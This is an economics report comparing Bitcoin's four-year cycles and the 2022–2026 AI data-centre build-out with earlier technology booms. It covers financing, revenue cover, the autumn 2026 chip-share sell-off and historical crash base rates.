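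Each boom has been smaller than the last. Bitcoin rose more than 500-fold from its 2011 low to its 2013 peak, but only about eightfold from its 2022 low to its 2025 peak. The busts have also become shallower, though the latest may not be over. It is already the longest, and Bitcoin would have to triple from its December low to reach its old peak.

Most of the latest drop happened in a few days. Bitcoin fell from about $59,700 on December 2, 2026, to below $41,000 on December 5. By the next evening it was back to about $46,000, according to the German news report *Bitcoin erholt sich etwas* (2026). ABC News' *Cryptocurrencies tumble as Bitcoin falls below $52,000* (2026) links the fall to a warning from US government agencies that advances in AI, combined with quantum computing, could threaten some encryption systems. The agencies said there was no immediate and widespread threat.

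But Bitcoin had lost half its value before the warning. The asset manager BlackRock, which sells a Bitcoin fund, attributes the fall partly to investors moving money from cryptocurrencies into AI-related shares.

### The halving

Many traders believe that bitcoin's booms and busts follow a four-year rhythm set by the "halving", a scheduled cut in the reward for "miners". Miners run computers that compete to add the next block of transactions to bitcoin's ledger, and the winner receives newly created coins. The ledger grows by one block about every ten minutes, and the software cuts the reward in half after every 210,000 blocks, or roughly four years.

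In the table, the days from each halving to the next major peak come from *Bitcoin Runs on a Clock* (Molnar, 2026), and the last column comes from *Regularity in Cryptocurrency Market Cycles* (Zatwarnicki, Stolarski and Lewoniewski, 2026). The growth rates follow from the reward and the number of coins in existence.

| Halving | New coins per block | Yearly growth in supply, before and after | Days to peak | Peak price as a multiple of halving-day price |
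|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | 25 | 25% to 12.5% | 371 | 100 |
| July 2016 | 12.5 | 8.3% to 4.2% | 525 | 30 |
| May 2020 | 6.25 | 3.6% to 1.8% | 546 | 7.9 |
| April 2024 | 3.125 | 1.7% to 0.8% | 534 | 1.9 |

The usual explanation is that miners have fewer coins to sell after a halving, so the price rises if demand stays the same. This was plausible in 2012, when the halving removed a large part of the new supply, but it is much weaker now. Belov (2026), in *Bitcoin's Four-Year Cycle*, calculated that investors withdrew $6.2 billion from American Bitcoin funds in November 2026, equal to the value of all the coins miners would receive in 7.7 months. Traders also know the schedule years ahead, so the price should reflect a halving before it happens.

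Even so, the last three peaks came within 21 days of each other when counted from the halving. Molnar asked how likely this was to happen by chance. If *n* peaks fall at random within a window of *W* days, the probability that they all lie within *r* days of each other is

*n*(*r*/*W*)^(*n*−1) − (*n*−1)(*r*/*W*)^*n*.

For three peaks, a spread of 21 days and a window of 1,458 days (a full halving period), this gives a probability of 0.06 percent. But the result depends on which peaks are included and how long the window is. Including the 2013 peak widens the spread to 175 days, and assuming that peaks would come within 700 days of a halving anyway shortens the window to 700 days. With both changes, the probability is 5 percent.

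Molnar's second test is better. Molnar cut Bitcoin's daily price changes into blocks of one to eight months and shuffled them to make 10,000 artificial price histories. In none of these did the three main peaks come at such similar times relative to the halvings as in the real history. But between 31 and 43 percent had three busts as similar in length as the real ones, so the halving isn't needed to explain why busts last about a year.

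Shuffling removes every connection to the calendar, including any effect of interest rates, so the test is evidence against pure chance but can't show that the halving is the cause. Molnar runs a media channel promoting the theory and acknowledges designing the tests after noticing the pattern.

### Interest rates as the rival explanation

When interest rates are low, investors give up little by holding an asset that pays no income. The Federal Reserve cut rates to almost zero before the boom of 2020–2021 and was raising them during the busts of 2018 and 2022. But rates were also near zero throughout the 2014 bust, and the Federal Reserve was cutting them when Bitcoin peaked in October 2025. The cycles therefore followed interest rates about half the time. Rates may matter again now. *Bitcoin Price Faces a 5% Treasury Yield Problem Ahead of the Fed* (Belov, 2026) describes government bond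 yields of 5 percent and expectations of further rate rises.

Molnar tested two related measures, growth in the American money supply and the gap between long-term and short-term bond yields. Both moved with later Bitcoin returns in one cycle and against them in the next two. This counts against a simple explanation based on easy money, though neither measure directly captures the level of interest rates. Ether, the second-largest cryptocurrency, has no halving but peaked at about the same times as Bitcoin. Molnar takes this as a sign that Bitcoin's halving sets the timing for the whole market, but a common cause would explain the pattern equally well.

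Both supporters and critics of the four-year theory have recently made wrong forecasts. In December 2025 the asset manager Grayscale predicted that the theory would fail and that Bitcoin might reach new highs in 2026, according to Coinspeaker. Bitcoin fell instead. Molnar had publicly predicted the October 2025 peak nine months in advance, but then forecast that the low would come between October 5 and November 16, 2026. Bitcoin set a new low on November 21, before the encryption warning, and a much deeper one in December.

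The pattern may be partly self-fulfilling, because traders who expect a peak about 18 months after a halving will sell around then. It rests on only three close matches, so it is a weak basis for predicting the next cycle and an even weaker one for predicting cycles in technologies that have no halving.

### What people use it for

Bitcoin's inventor described it as a payment system, but few people use it that way. The main network can handle only about seven transactions a second, while Visa averaged about 7,400 in its 2024 financial year. El Salvador required businesses to accept Bitcoin in 2021 and dropped the requirement in 2025.

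Transaction fees are a better measure of what users will pay. VanEck's *Mid-July 2026 Bitcoin ChainCheck* (2026) puts miners' total revenue at $28.5 million a day, with Bitcoin at about $63,700. At that price, the 450 or so new coins created each day were worth about $28.7 million, so fees made up very little of the revenue. Even at 2 percent of revenue, fees would have come to about $200 million a year, on a network whose coins were worth nearly $1.3 trillion.

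Stablecoins, tokens that an issuer promises to exchange for a fixed amount of ordinary money, usually one dollar, have a clearer use. People use them to move money between exchanges, send it abroad, or hold dollars in countries with unstable currencies. About $300 billion worth existed in late 2025. The issuers invest the dollars they receive, so at an interest rate of 4 percent they would earn about $12 billion a year, none of which would go to Bitcoin owners.

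The other large source of revenue is trading, which rises and falls with the boom because customers trade more when prices are rising. Coinbase, the biggest American exchange, had revenue of $7.8 billion in 2021, $3.2 billion in 2022 and $6.6 billion in 2024. The total value of stablecoins in circulation also fell by about a third between the spring of 2022 and the fall of 2023. Much of the demand for crypto services disappears in a bust, unlike the demand for rail transport.

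Zatwarnicki and colleagues put the total value of all cryptocurrencies at $4.22 trillion at the October 2025 peak. On December 4, 2026, it was less than $2 trillion. Use did not fall by more than half in those fourteen months, so most of the drop must reflect a change in what investors expected other investors to pay.

### Why the money came back

Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, set out a standard model that splits a price into the value of expected future income and an extra amount that buyers pay because they expect to resell. For an asset with no income, the extra amount is the whole price. It can last as long as buyers expect it to grow fast enough to justify the risk. Suppose they want an average return of 10 percent a year and see a 20 percent chance each year of losing everything. The price must then rise 37.5 percent in each year that it survives, since 0.8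 × 1.375 = 1.10.

In this model, the price can recover from a bust whenever enough people expect others to buy, because no revenue figure can prove the buyers wrong. Supporters would say that gold works in much the same way and has kept its value for centuries. The comparison is fair, although Bitcoin has a much shorter history and Fortune (2026) describes it as trading sometimes like technology shares and sometimes like gold.

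Bitcoin also had no debts or payroll, so unlike eToys, it couldn't go bankrupt before buyers returned. When miners switch off their machines, the software makes mining easier at its next adjustment, which happens about every two weeks, and the remaining miners keep the ledger running.

Each boom also brought in new kinds of buyers. In 2017, many came to buy newly invented coins. In 2020 and 2021, some companies put their cash into Bitcoin. In January 2024, American regulators approved funds that let people invest in it through an ordinary brokerage account. Zatwarnicki and colleagues found that daily views of Wikipedia's Bitcoin article peaked at 231,000 in the 2016–2020 cycle but at 13,000 in the current one, while the market grew about sixfold. Large investors may have replaced curious beginners, though people may also be looking up Bitcoin elsewhere.

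Past recoveries encouraged people to buy again. In each of the three busts from 2013 to 2022, Bitcoin's price rose between 69 and 119 percent in the year after its low. Not every cryptocurrency recovered as well. Bitcoin Cash, which split from Bitcoin in 2017, approached $4,000 that December but did not reach half that price in the 2021 boom.

### What happened to the miners

Mining is the part of the industry that has to earn back construction costs. Modern Bitcoin mining machines contain chips that can do only one calculation, so the machines are nearly worthless when mining is unprofitable. In late 2018, some Chinese miners sold outdated machines by weight. In the next bust, the price of efficient new machines fell by more than 80 percent between late 2021 and late 2022.

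A recovery in Bitcoin's price didn't restore the earnings of people who had bought mining machines at the market's peak. In November 2021, a unit of mining power (one quadrillion guesses a second) earned roughly $400 a day. In July 2026, with Bitcoin at a similar price, it earned $30.60, according to VanEck. The 2024 halving had cut the number of new coins issued, and miners had installed about six times as much computing power to compete for them. British railways had the same problem in the late 1840s.

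Bitcoin mining sites kept more of their value than the mining machines did, because the sites had land, transformers and permission to draw large amounts of electricity. New data centers can wait years for a grid connection. Core Scientific, one of the largest American miners, went bankrupt in December 2022 and emerged in January 2024. That June it agreed to host AI chips for CoreWeave under 12-year contracts. CoreWeave had begun by mining ether on graphics chips. Unlike Bitcoin machines, these chips can also run AI. Ether mining ended in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT came out.

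More miners have followed. VanEck, which has money in Bitcoin, says the terms of such deals were improving in July 2026. Its examples are a lease between the miner TeraWulf and the AI company Anthropic, and a $6.6 billion deal by CleanSpark. Conversion is expensive, mainly because an AI data center needs better cooling and backup power than a mining shed. A basic shed costs less than $1 million per megawatt, while an AI data center costs around $10 million per megawatt before chips. The money the old owners lost therefore bought little of use to AI beyond the power connection, and they were lucky that another boom needed it.

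### What carries over to other technologies

Bitcoin's quick recoveries are a poor guide to technologies that require construction. After the last three completed busts, Bitcoin took 28 to 39 months to regain its peak. Someone who owned coins and had no debt could wait. A company whose equipment lasts five years would have used up 47 to 65 percent of the equipment's life in that time, while still owing interest. The miners' experience is more relevant, and it closely resembles that of the railways and telecom companies.

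Cryptocurrency booms also did less damage to everyone else than most construction booms. Stella (2026), in *ECHO*, notes that the 2022 bust stayed largely within the industry, even after the stablecoin TerraUSD collapsed and the exchange FTX failed, though FTX's failure also cut off a source of grants for AI safety. Banks had lent relatively little against cryptocurrencies, and few other businesses depended on them, whereas many had depended on American railroad construction in 1873.

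Investors can return to a technology soon after a bust, before it has earned much. This pattern may carry over to AI, though more to share prices than to data centers, which need money throughout the slump. Counting Bitcoin's four complete cycles as four separate cases in a base rate would be a mistake, because they involve the same asset and many of the same investors, who had learned from each recovery to expect another.

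## The AI build-out since 2022

The AI boom was four years old in early December 2026, counting from OpenAI's release of ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, but share prices and construction have different starting points.

Few companies that only develop AI were publicly traded before 2026, so the best measure of share prices is the PHLX Semiconductor Index, which tracks large chip companies. It hit a low of about 2,160 in mid-October 2022, several weeks before ChatGPT came out, and had doubled by early 2024. Data center construction took off later. Most of the money for it comes from "hyperscalers", the few very large companies with global data center networks, such as Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta. Their capital spending was roughly flat in 2023 and began to climb steeply in 2024.

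| Series | Start | Highest point so far | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip share prices | October 2022 | June 22, 2026 | 36% below the peak |
| Capital spending | 2024 | 2026 | Still rising |
| Use | November 2022 | Late 2026 | Still growing |

If June was the peak, chip shares rose for 44 months. The other two series have no end date yet and have lasted at least three and four years respectively. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) spread faster than the personal computer or the internet, with about 53 percent of people adopting it within three years.

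### How much the companies are spending

The four hyperscalers spent about $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). Their latest plans for 2026, listed in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026), add up to as much as $740 billion. That is about 2.3 percent of US GDP, nearly twice the 1.2 percent that telecom companies spent in 2000 but less than half the share that American railroads spent at their peak.

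Some of this money goes abroad, and some would have been spent without AI. Business Engineer's *The Shape of The AI Economy*, which summarizes a study by the research firm Exponential View, gives totals of $268 billion in 2024, $459 billion in 2025 and $848 billion in 2026, including smaller data center companies. About $535 billion of the 2026 total is above the pre-boom trend, and this excess would equal 1.7 percent of GDP.

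Spending could go much higher. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, estimates that an AI data center drawing one gigawatt of power costs about $41 billion. If American companies find the money to complete the 183 gigawatts he projects by 2032 and continue work on later projects, they will spend $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032, an average of 3.6 percent of GDP a year. He calls this larger than any earlier American infrastructure boom, including the railroads. Since railroad spending reached nearly 5 percent of GDP in its peak year, the comparison can hold only for averages over several years.

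About two-thirds of the cost of such a data center is computing equipment, which wears out or becomes obsolete far sooner than railway track.

By late October 2026, the four hyperscalers and Oracle, a smaller cloud company, had promised more than $3 trillion in future spending, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026). The total covers equipment, energy, leases of up to 30 years and some spending unrelated to AI. Like the British shareholders of the 1840s, these companies will owe much of the money whatever happens to share prices. But Warren and Gildea (2026) point out in *What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI* that companies can still cut orders for chips that have not been delivered.

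### From cash to debt

Until 2024 the hyperscalers paid for almost all their construction with cash from their existing businesses. In the third quarter of 2025, the largest American technology companies spent more on capital investment than they earned from operations for the first time, according to Liberty Street Economics' *AI's Macroeconomic Challenges and Promises* (2026). Van Nieuwerburgh expects the same for 2026 as a whole. Alphabet and Meta now have negative free cash flow, according to The Next Web, so their running costs and capital spending together exceed the cash coming in.

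Companies are borrowing to fill the gap. In the fall of 2025 Oracle sold $18 billion of bonds and took out a $38 billion private loan, according to ComSoc Techblog's *Expose* (2025). The cost of insuring Oracle's debt against default more than doubled. According to the economist Torsten Slok, quoted in DSHR's Blog (2026), by mid-2026 AI accounted for nearly half of new investment-grade bonds (those that rating agencies consider fairly safe) and 87 percent of venture capital.

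Another method keeps much of the debt out of the hyperscaler's accounts. Details vary, but a typical deal works like this:

1. A hyperscaler agrees to rent a data center for many years.
2. Investors set up a separate company to own the building and put in part of the money.
3. That company borrows the rest. Lenders accept the risk because the tenant is large and profitable.
4. The hyperscaler's rent pays the interest.

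Meta used this kind of structure for its Hyperion data center. Van Nieuwerburgh warns that these deals can put a lot of debt on the building even when the tenant appears to owe little. The debt may also outlast the equipment's value. If the tenant leaves when its lease allows, the lenders are left with a specialized building and perhaps old chips.

"Neoclouds", newer companies that rent out AI chips, are in a weaker position because they have no older business to pay the interest. On November 5, 2026, the cost of insuring the debt of CoreWeave, one of the largest, reached a record, according to Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026). Shares in CoreWeave and its rival Nebius had lost at least half their value in a month. Interest rates have also risen for everyone. The US government was paying about 5.07 percent to borrow for ten years on December 3, according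 to 楚楚 (2026), in *道指终结七连阳*. Neoclouds pay more than the government. Once a company with $20 billion of debt has refinanced, each extra percentage point adds $200 million a year to its interest bill.

Suppliers also fund their customers, as Lucent and other telecom equipment makers did in the 1990s. In November 2025, Microsoft announced that it would invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, up to $10 billion. In return, Anthropic committed to buying $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft, which would run on Nvidia chips. Some of the investors' money would come back to them as sales. DeLong, in *Exponential View Has an Informed View of the Money Flows*, calls many payments within the AI sector "very funny money". The danger is smaller than it was at Lucent if the customer has a large income of its own and the investors hold shares instead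 of loans. But a supplier that invests in a customer can lose both its investment and its future orders if the customer fails.

### Anthropic's flotation

Companies can also raise money by selling shares. Anthropic priced its initial public offering on November 18, 2026, at $83 a share, above its proposed range. It raised more than $81.3 billion at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026). It therefore sold only about 5 percent of the company. The offering was the largest ever by initial proceeds. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, had raised $75 billion in June, or $85.7 billion after its banks used an option to sell more shares.

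Anthropic's shares opened the next day at $111.50, and its market value briefly exceeded $2 trillion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026) reported that the shares closed at just over $97, 17 percent above the offer price, on a day when American share indexes were at seven-month lows. Anthropic had set aside up to 20 percent of the offering for individual investors.

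The IPO shows that investors would still pay a high price for a leading AI company during a sell-off. But Anthropic has committed to spending about eleven times what it raised. Its prospectus lists $900.9 billion of infrastructure commitments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Open 34% Above IPO Price as Prospectus Details Infrastructure Commitments* (2026).

### What customers pay

The same prospectus shows that Anthropic's revenue was $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. *Madness and mayhem* (Azhar, 2026) reports that its quarterly revenue growth has slowed from 147 percent to 45 percent. If those rates describe the second and third quarters, Anthropic took in about $17 billion in the third quarter, a pace of $67 billion a year.

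OpenAI's annualized revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and almost 20 percent below its own target. Ehsan (2026), in *Chip Stocks Plunge as the SOX Falls 6.4%*, takes these figures from the *Wall Street Journal*. OpenAI's third-quarter revenue was $10 billion, almost three times as much as a year earlier, but its adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026).

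Anthropic counts the full value of sales it makes through partners and OpenAI doesn't, so Anthropic isn't necessarily the larger business. OpenAI's annualized revenue would be around $70 billion if calculated Anthropic's way, according to Axios' *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (2026).

Adding up the revenue of every AI company would count some money several times. If a programmer pays $100 for a coding tool, the tool's maker might pay Anthropic $60 to use its model, and Anthropic might pay $30 of that to a data center operator. The three companies would report a total of $190 in revenue, although the customer paid only $100. Exponential View traces these payments through the accounts of more than 1,000 companies and counts the $100 once.

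By this method, AI revenue was $188 billion in the twelve months to October 2026. By then it had reached a pace of $345 billion a year, 4.2 times the pace a year earlier. Other companies' revenue must therefore have grown quickly while OpenAI's stayed flat, unless the slowdown is too recent to appear in the total.

### Does revenue cover the data centers?

In the first quarter of 2026, customers spent $30 billion on AI while data center builders spent almost $100 billion on chips, according to DeLong's reading of Exponential View's figures. The chips will be in use for several years, so only part of their cost belongs to that quarter. Comparing revenue with construction spending over the same period therefore makes a young technology look worse than it is.

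Revenue cover allows for this. It is the yearly revenue from users divided by the yearly cost of the infrastructure in service. Exponential View calculates that cost by spreading the price of chips over six years and the price of buildings over 14 (depreciation), so chips bought for $6 billion add $1 billion a year for six years.

Revenue first exceeded depreciation at the end of 2025. *New data suggests AI investments are starting to pay off* reports revenue of $25 billion and depreciation of $21 billion for the first quarter of 2026, so revenue was 119 percent of depreciation. Warren and Gildea now put this ratio at 143 percent.

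The result depends heavily on how long chips last. Exponential View found that an eight-year life would have raised the first-quarter figure from 119 to 136 percent, which implies that chips make up about half of the yearly cost. But chips are about 60 percent of the cost of building a data center, and if everything else lasted 14 years, they would make up 78 percent of the yearly cost. The table shows what the 143 percent figure would become under each assumption.

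| Life of a chip | Chips are 50% of yearly cost | Chips are 78% of yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| 8 years | 163% | 178% |
| 6 years | 143% | 143% |
| 4 years | 114% | 103% |
| 3 years | 95% | 80% |

The estimate therefore holds if chips last four years, but not if they last only three. Rental prices suggest that older chips remain useful. On a one-year contract, Nvidia's H100 chip, which came out in 2022, cost $1.70 an hour in mid-2025 and $2.40 by mid-2026. Some eight-year-old chips still earn good returns. However, computing power was scarce when these prices were set, and a fall in demand would probably affect old chips first.

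Depreciation also leaves out electricity, staff and interest. Exponential View's mid-2026 study put depreciation for the year at $111 billion and calculated that the industry needed $223 billion of revenue, about 200 percent of depreciation, to leave a reasonable margin. If the latest estimate of 143 percent measures costs in the same way, revenue covers the equipment but may not cover the other costs.

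OpenAI spends about two dollars for every dollar it earns, and investors supply the difference, so some of what it pays data center operators comes from investors. The estimate may count those payments as infrastructure revenue, in which case part of that revenue would disappear if investors stopped funding OpenAI.

The largest problem is that most of the cost is still to come. Data centers add nothing to the yearly cost until they open, and companies are spending almost five times as much on AI in 2026 as they are writing off. Warren and Gildea estimate that revenue must grow 64 percent a year, or 2.7-fold over two years, to cover the data centers committed for that period. Revenue is now 143 percent of the yearly cost, so if "cover" means just breaking even, the yearly cost would be almost four times today's after two years.

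Odlyzko's figures imply that British railway revenue had to grow between 37 and 52 percent a year from 1845 to 1850 to satisfy investors, when it had been growing about 17 percent a year. AI revenue needs to grow faster, at 64 percent a year, or about 13 percent a quarter, but it has recently been growing 43 percent a quarter. Growth could slow by more than two-thirds and still be enough, though it could not stop altogether, as OpenAI's did this autumn.

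Falling prices make future growth hard to predict. AI companies charge by the token, a unit of text about as long as a short word, and the average price fell by about 90 percent in 18 months. Exponential View found that each 10 percent price cut leads customers to use 12 to 18 percent more tokens. Each cut therefore raises total spending by 0.8 to 6 percent (0.90 × 1.12 = 1.008 and 0.90 × 1.18 = 1.062). Price cuts can't sustain 64 percent growth without new users and new uses, such as AI agents, which can use about a thousand times as many tokens as a chat.

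The consulting firm Bain applies a harsher test. It calculated in the fall of 2026 that AI will need $6 trillion in yearly revenue by 2031 to justify construction that is heading for $1.5 trillion a year (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI spending is racing toward $1.5T a year*). Revenue would have to grow about 77 percent a year for five years to reach that from $345 billion. The two tests differ mostly because Exponential View counts data centers that companies have already committed to, while Bain assumes that the boom continues.

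### The autumn 2026 sell-off

The chip index has fallen by more than a third since its June record. Most of these closing prices come from Ehsan, and the end-2025 figure comes from EconoTimes' *PHLX Semiconductor Sector Index Retains 35.9% 2026 Gain After Dec. 2 Drop* (2026).

| Date | Closing price | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2025 | 7,083 | |
| April 23, 2026 | 10,079 | First close above 10,000 |
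| June 22 | 14,635 | Record |
| November 13 | 10,146 | One-day fall of 12.25% on November 5 |
| November 27 | 9,187 | Falls of 10.73% on November 20 and 7.88% on November 24 |
| December 3 | 10,002 | Brief recovery |
| December 4 | 9,362 | One-day fall of 6.4% |

The index has lost everything it gained after April but is still 32 percent higher than at the end of 2025. Other technology shares held up for longer. The Nasdaq Composite set its record on October 6, more than three months after chip shares peaked.

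The fall on November 5 followed the US midterm elections, in which the Democrats won control of Congress and voters in many places backed limits on data centers. Share prices rose at first. *Wall Street's best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day* (Gioino, 2026) reports that American shares lost roughly $3 trillion in value a day later, as investors feared that new Democratic governors might halt construction. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that construction pauses could threaten about 30 percent of the data center capacity the United States expects to add in 2028.

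Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, left and then returned after President Trump intervened, and senators questioned him on December 3 about the smuggling of Nvidia chips to China. The company then delayed its quarterly filing. Its shares have fallen 36 percent in six months, according to *Nvidia Stock Slaughtered After Jensen Huang's Disastrous Testimony* (Tangermann, 2026), although its earnings have kept rising. These troubles can't explain the whole sell-off, because shares of its rival AMD fell further than Nvidia's on November 5 and almost as far on December 4. News of OpenAI's flat revenue, which bears directly on demand for chips, came out just before the December fall.

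### A correction or the end?

Azhar, who founded Exponential View, considers the sell-off a correction, in which investors are leaving weak companies for strong ones. Large businesses told his team that they intend to spend more on AI next year, and he expects limits on new data centers to help the hyperscalers that already own many. Anthropic's flotation nine days after he wrote this fits his view, as does the chip index's recovery from an earlier, slightly larger fall. The index dropped about 40 percent between July 2024 and April 2025, then roughly doubled by the end of 2025.

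The case that the boom is ending rests mainly on funding. In 2024 the hyperscalers could pay for construction themselves, so a fall in share prices hardly affected their plans. They now depend partly on lenders, interest rates are higher, and the neoclouds may struggle to borrow at all. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) argue that even the five largest technology companies risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow in line with their spending.

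The economist Storm argued in late 2025 that AI revenue would never grow enough to cover the cost of the planned data centers, and that heavy borrowing would make the collapse worse. Revenue has since quadrupled, which weakens the first claim, but the warning about debt looks stronger than it did a year ago.

Rising construction spending is weak evidence that the boom is continuing, because spending can keep growing after share prices peak. British railway spending more than tripled in the two years after share prices peaked in 1845, and American telecom spending grew for about nine months after the Nasdaq's peak in 2000. If the boom in chip shares ended in June 2026, the hyperscalers' spending could still keep rising well into 2027. Revenue is a better guide. So far it suggests a correction rather than the end of the boom, at least for companies that can still pay for much of their own construction,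 but the boom may already be over for the neoclouds.

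## How often booms end in busts, and how soon

The six technologies have produced eight completed booms with usable dates, counting Bitcoin's four full cycles as one. The table compares these booms with the AI boom so far. Figures are in months except in the last column.

| Boom | Start to share price peak | Peak to trough | Share price peak to spending peak | Years to regain the old peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
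| British railways, 1830s | About 12 | 12 to 84 | About 36 | Unknown |
| British railways, 1840s | About 20 | 51 | About 24 | Unknown |
| British railways, 1860s | About 48 | About 12 | 0 or earlier | Unknown |
| American railroads, 1865–1873 | 101 (to the panic) | Unknown | 12 to 24 before the panic | 8 (construction only) |
| British electric lighting, 1882 | About 5 | About 20 | About 0 | Unknown |
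| American electricity and radio, 1920s | 18 | 34 | About 12 | About 36 |
| Internet and telecoms, 1990s | 55 | 31 | About 9 | 15 |
| Bitcoin, median of four cycles | 30 | 12 | Not applicable | 2.7 |
| AI chip shares | 44, if June 2026 was the peak | 5 so far | Spending still rising | Not yet |
| **Median** | 20 | 26 | 11 | 15 |
| **Range** | 5 to 55 | 12 to 51 | 0 to 36 | 2.7 to 36 |

The medians leave out AI, whose boom may not be over, and the American railroads, whose dates come from the panic of 1873 and track mileage. They also leave out the uncertain fall of the 1830s. The row for the 1920s combines the rise in RCA's shares with the fall in the utility index. The start date of the 1840s boom is fairly certain because, according to the Croatian news site Advance, the railway share index doubled between 1843 and 1845.

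The ranges are more informative than the medians. Share prices rose for five months to four and a half years, then fell for one to four years. Hard times could last longer than the fall in share prices. Tiarsmith (2026), in *By 1873, The Railroad Boom Had Built Some Of The Largest Fortunes*, puts the depression after the panic of 1873 at five years. The median recovery time means very little because it is the middle of only three very different figures.

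Chip shares rose for 44 months in the AI boom, longer than shares did in five of the seven other booms with a share price peak. J.P. Morgan Asset Management's *AI-conscious asset allocation* describes the AI boom as moving faster than any earlier surge of investment in a technology, which may be true of spending but not of how long shares rose.

Six of the eight completed booms ended in heavy losses for investors. The exceptions are the British railway booms of the 1830s, when shareholders who kept paying did well in the end, and the 1860s, when leading shares lost at most about a quarter of their value. But these eight are famous partly because of how they ended, so six in eight is probably too high a base rate. A better estimate needs a sample chosen without regard to how the booms ended.

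### How often prices crash after doubling

Greenwood and colleagues built such a sample from the monthly returns of US industries between 1926 and 2014. They chose industries whose shares had doubled in two years, both outright and relative to the market. The shares also had to have returned at least 50 percent over five years, which excluded industries that were only recovering from a slump. Each industry needed at least ten companies, so that one successful firm could not qualify on its own. The researchers defined a crash as a fall of 40 percent or more from a high within two years of the industry qualifying.

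Forty run-ups qualified, and 21 of them (53 percent) ended in a crash. In an ordinary two-year period, an industry had a 14 percent chance of one. Crashes were more common after bigger run-ups. When the economists lowered the qualifying gain to 50 percent, 20 percent of run-ups ended in a crash, and when they raised it to 150 percent, 12 of 15 did.

Volatile industries would have more booms and more crashes even if booms did not lead to crashes. When Greenwood and colleagues controlled for how volatile each industry's shares had been before the run-up began, the link between past gains and later crashes weakened by only about an eighth.

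They repeated the exercise with 107 run-ups in 31 other countries between 1987 and 2012, and 53 of those crashed. That rate is almost the same as in the United States, but it is less striking because foreign industries crashed more often in general, in 24 percent of two-year periods.

The two-year deadline could exclude a large but slow decline. British railway shares lost 64 percent between 1845 and 1849, but if they had fallen at a steady rate, they would have been down only 38 percent after two years and might have just missed counting as a crash.

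Studies of whole technologies find more busts than this. William Gildea examined nearly 800 technologies over three centuries and found about 200 booms that needed a physical build-out, according to Warren and Gildea. Three in four of these booms ended in a bust, including those in British bicycle makers in the 1890s and American nuclear power in the 1970s. In the busts, share prices fell by a median of 58 percent within three years of their peak. *The AI Boom Is Bound to Bust* cites another study, in which 37 of 51 innovations from the 19th and 20th centuries led to bubbles.

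Gildea's figures are compatible with those of Greenwood and colleagues. Gildea's "three in four" counts busts that came at any time, while Greenwood and colleagues' "21 in 40" counts only severe falls within two years. Greenwood and colleagues also included any industry whose shares soared, such as coal and precious metals, whereas Gildea's booms all required construction. Gildea's figures also imply that most technologies never had a build-out boom, and that only about one in five had a boom that ended in a bust.

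Cambridge Judge Business School's *Report reminds that hot tech doesn’t equate with bubbles* (2026) summarizes a yearbook of long-term investment returns, which found that American technology shares had beaten the wider market even for someone who bought at the peak in March 2000 and held for a quarter of a century. That investor needed to own a broad collection of shares instead of a few companies like eToys.

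### How precise are these percentages?

Even a well-chosen sample can mislead if it is small. A 95 percent interval gives the range of true crash rates reasonably consistent with the observed count. For 21 crashes in 40 run-ups, the lower limit is the rate at which 21 or more crashes would occur only 2.5 percent of the time, and the upper limit is the rate at which 21 or fewer would occur that rarely.

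| Sample | Busts or crashes | Share | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed booms in the first table | 6 of 8 | 75% | 35–97% |
| US industries up 100 percent | 21 of 40 | 53% | 36–68% |
| US industries up 150 percent | 12 of 15 | 80% | 52–96% |
| Foreign industries up 100 percent | 53 of 107 | 50% | 40–59% |
| Innovations of the 19th and 20th centuries | 37 of 51 | 73% | 58–84% |
| Build-out booms | About 150 of 200 | 75% | 68–81% |

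Six of the eight booms ended in busts, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from one in three to nearly 100%. The other intervals look narrower, but they assume that each episode is independent of the others.

The 40 American run-ups are not independent of one another. They include four industries from the boom of the late 1920s (cars, chemicals, electrical equipment and utilities) and four from the late 1990s (software, hardware, electronic equipment and measuring equipment). The industries in each group were part of the same stock market and largely shared the same crash.

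A standard correction shows how much this matters. If *n* episodes come in groups of *m*, and the outcomes within a group have a correlation of *ρ*, they contain about as much information as

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

independent episodes. Suppose the 40 run-ups came in groups of four with a correlation of 0.5. They would then be worth 40 / 2.5 = 16 independent episodes. Eight crashes in 16 give an interval of 25 to 75 percent. If all four industries in a group always shared the same fate, there would be only ten independent episodes, and the interval would be 19 to 81 percent.

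The foreign sample has the same problem. Greenwood and colleagues found the dot-com boom separately in Germany, Britain, Japan, France, Hong Kong, Singapore, Norway and Switzerland. If run-ups come in groups of eight with the same correlation, the 107 run-ups carry about as much information as 24 independent ones, and the interval widens from 40–59 percent to 29–71 percent.

The group sizes and the correlation are guesses, so these wider intervals are only illustrations. Even with them, the crash rate after a doubling seems unlikely to be as low as the ordinary rate of 14 percent, but it could easily be a third or two-thirds. Gildea's interval would widen too, because a single financial crisis can end booms in several technologies at once.

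### Prices usually rise further first

Selling after a run-up would not have helped on average, even though the chance of a crash was one in two. The 40 American run-ups returned an average of 7 percent over the following year and 0 percent over two years. The two-year average combines the industries that crashed, which returned −42 percent, with the others, which returned 46 percent.

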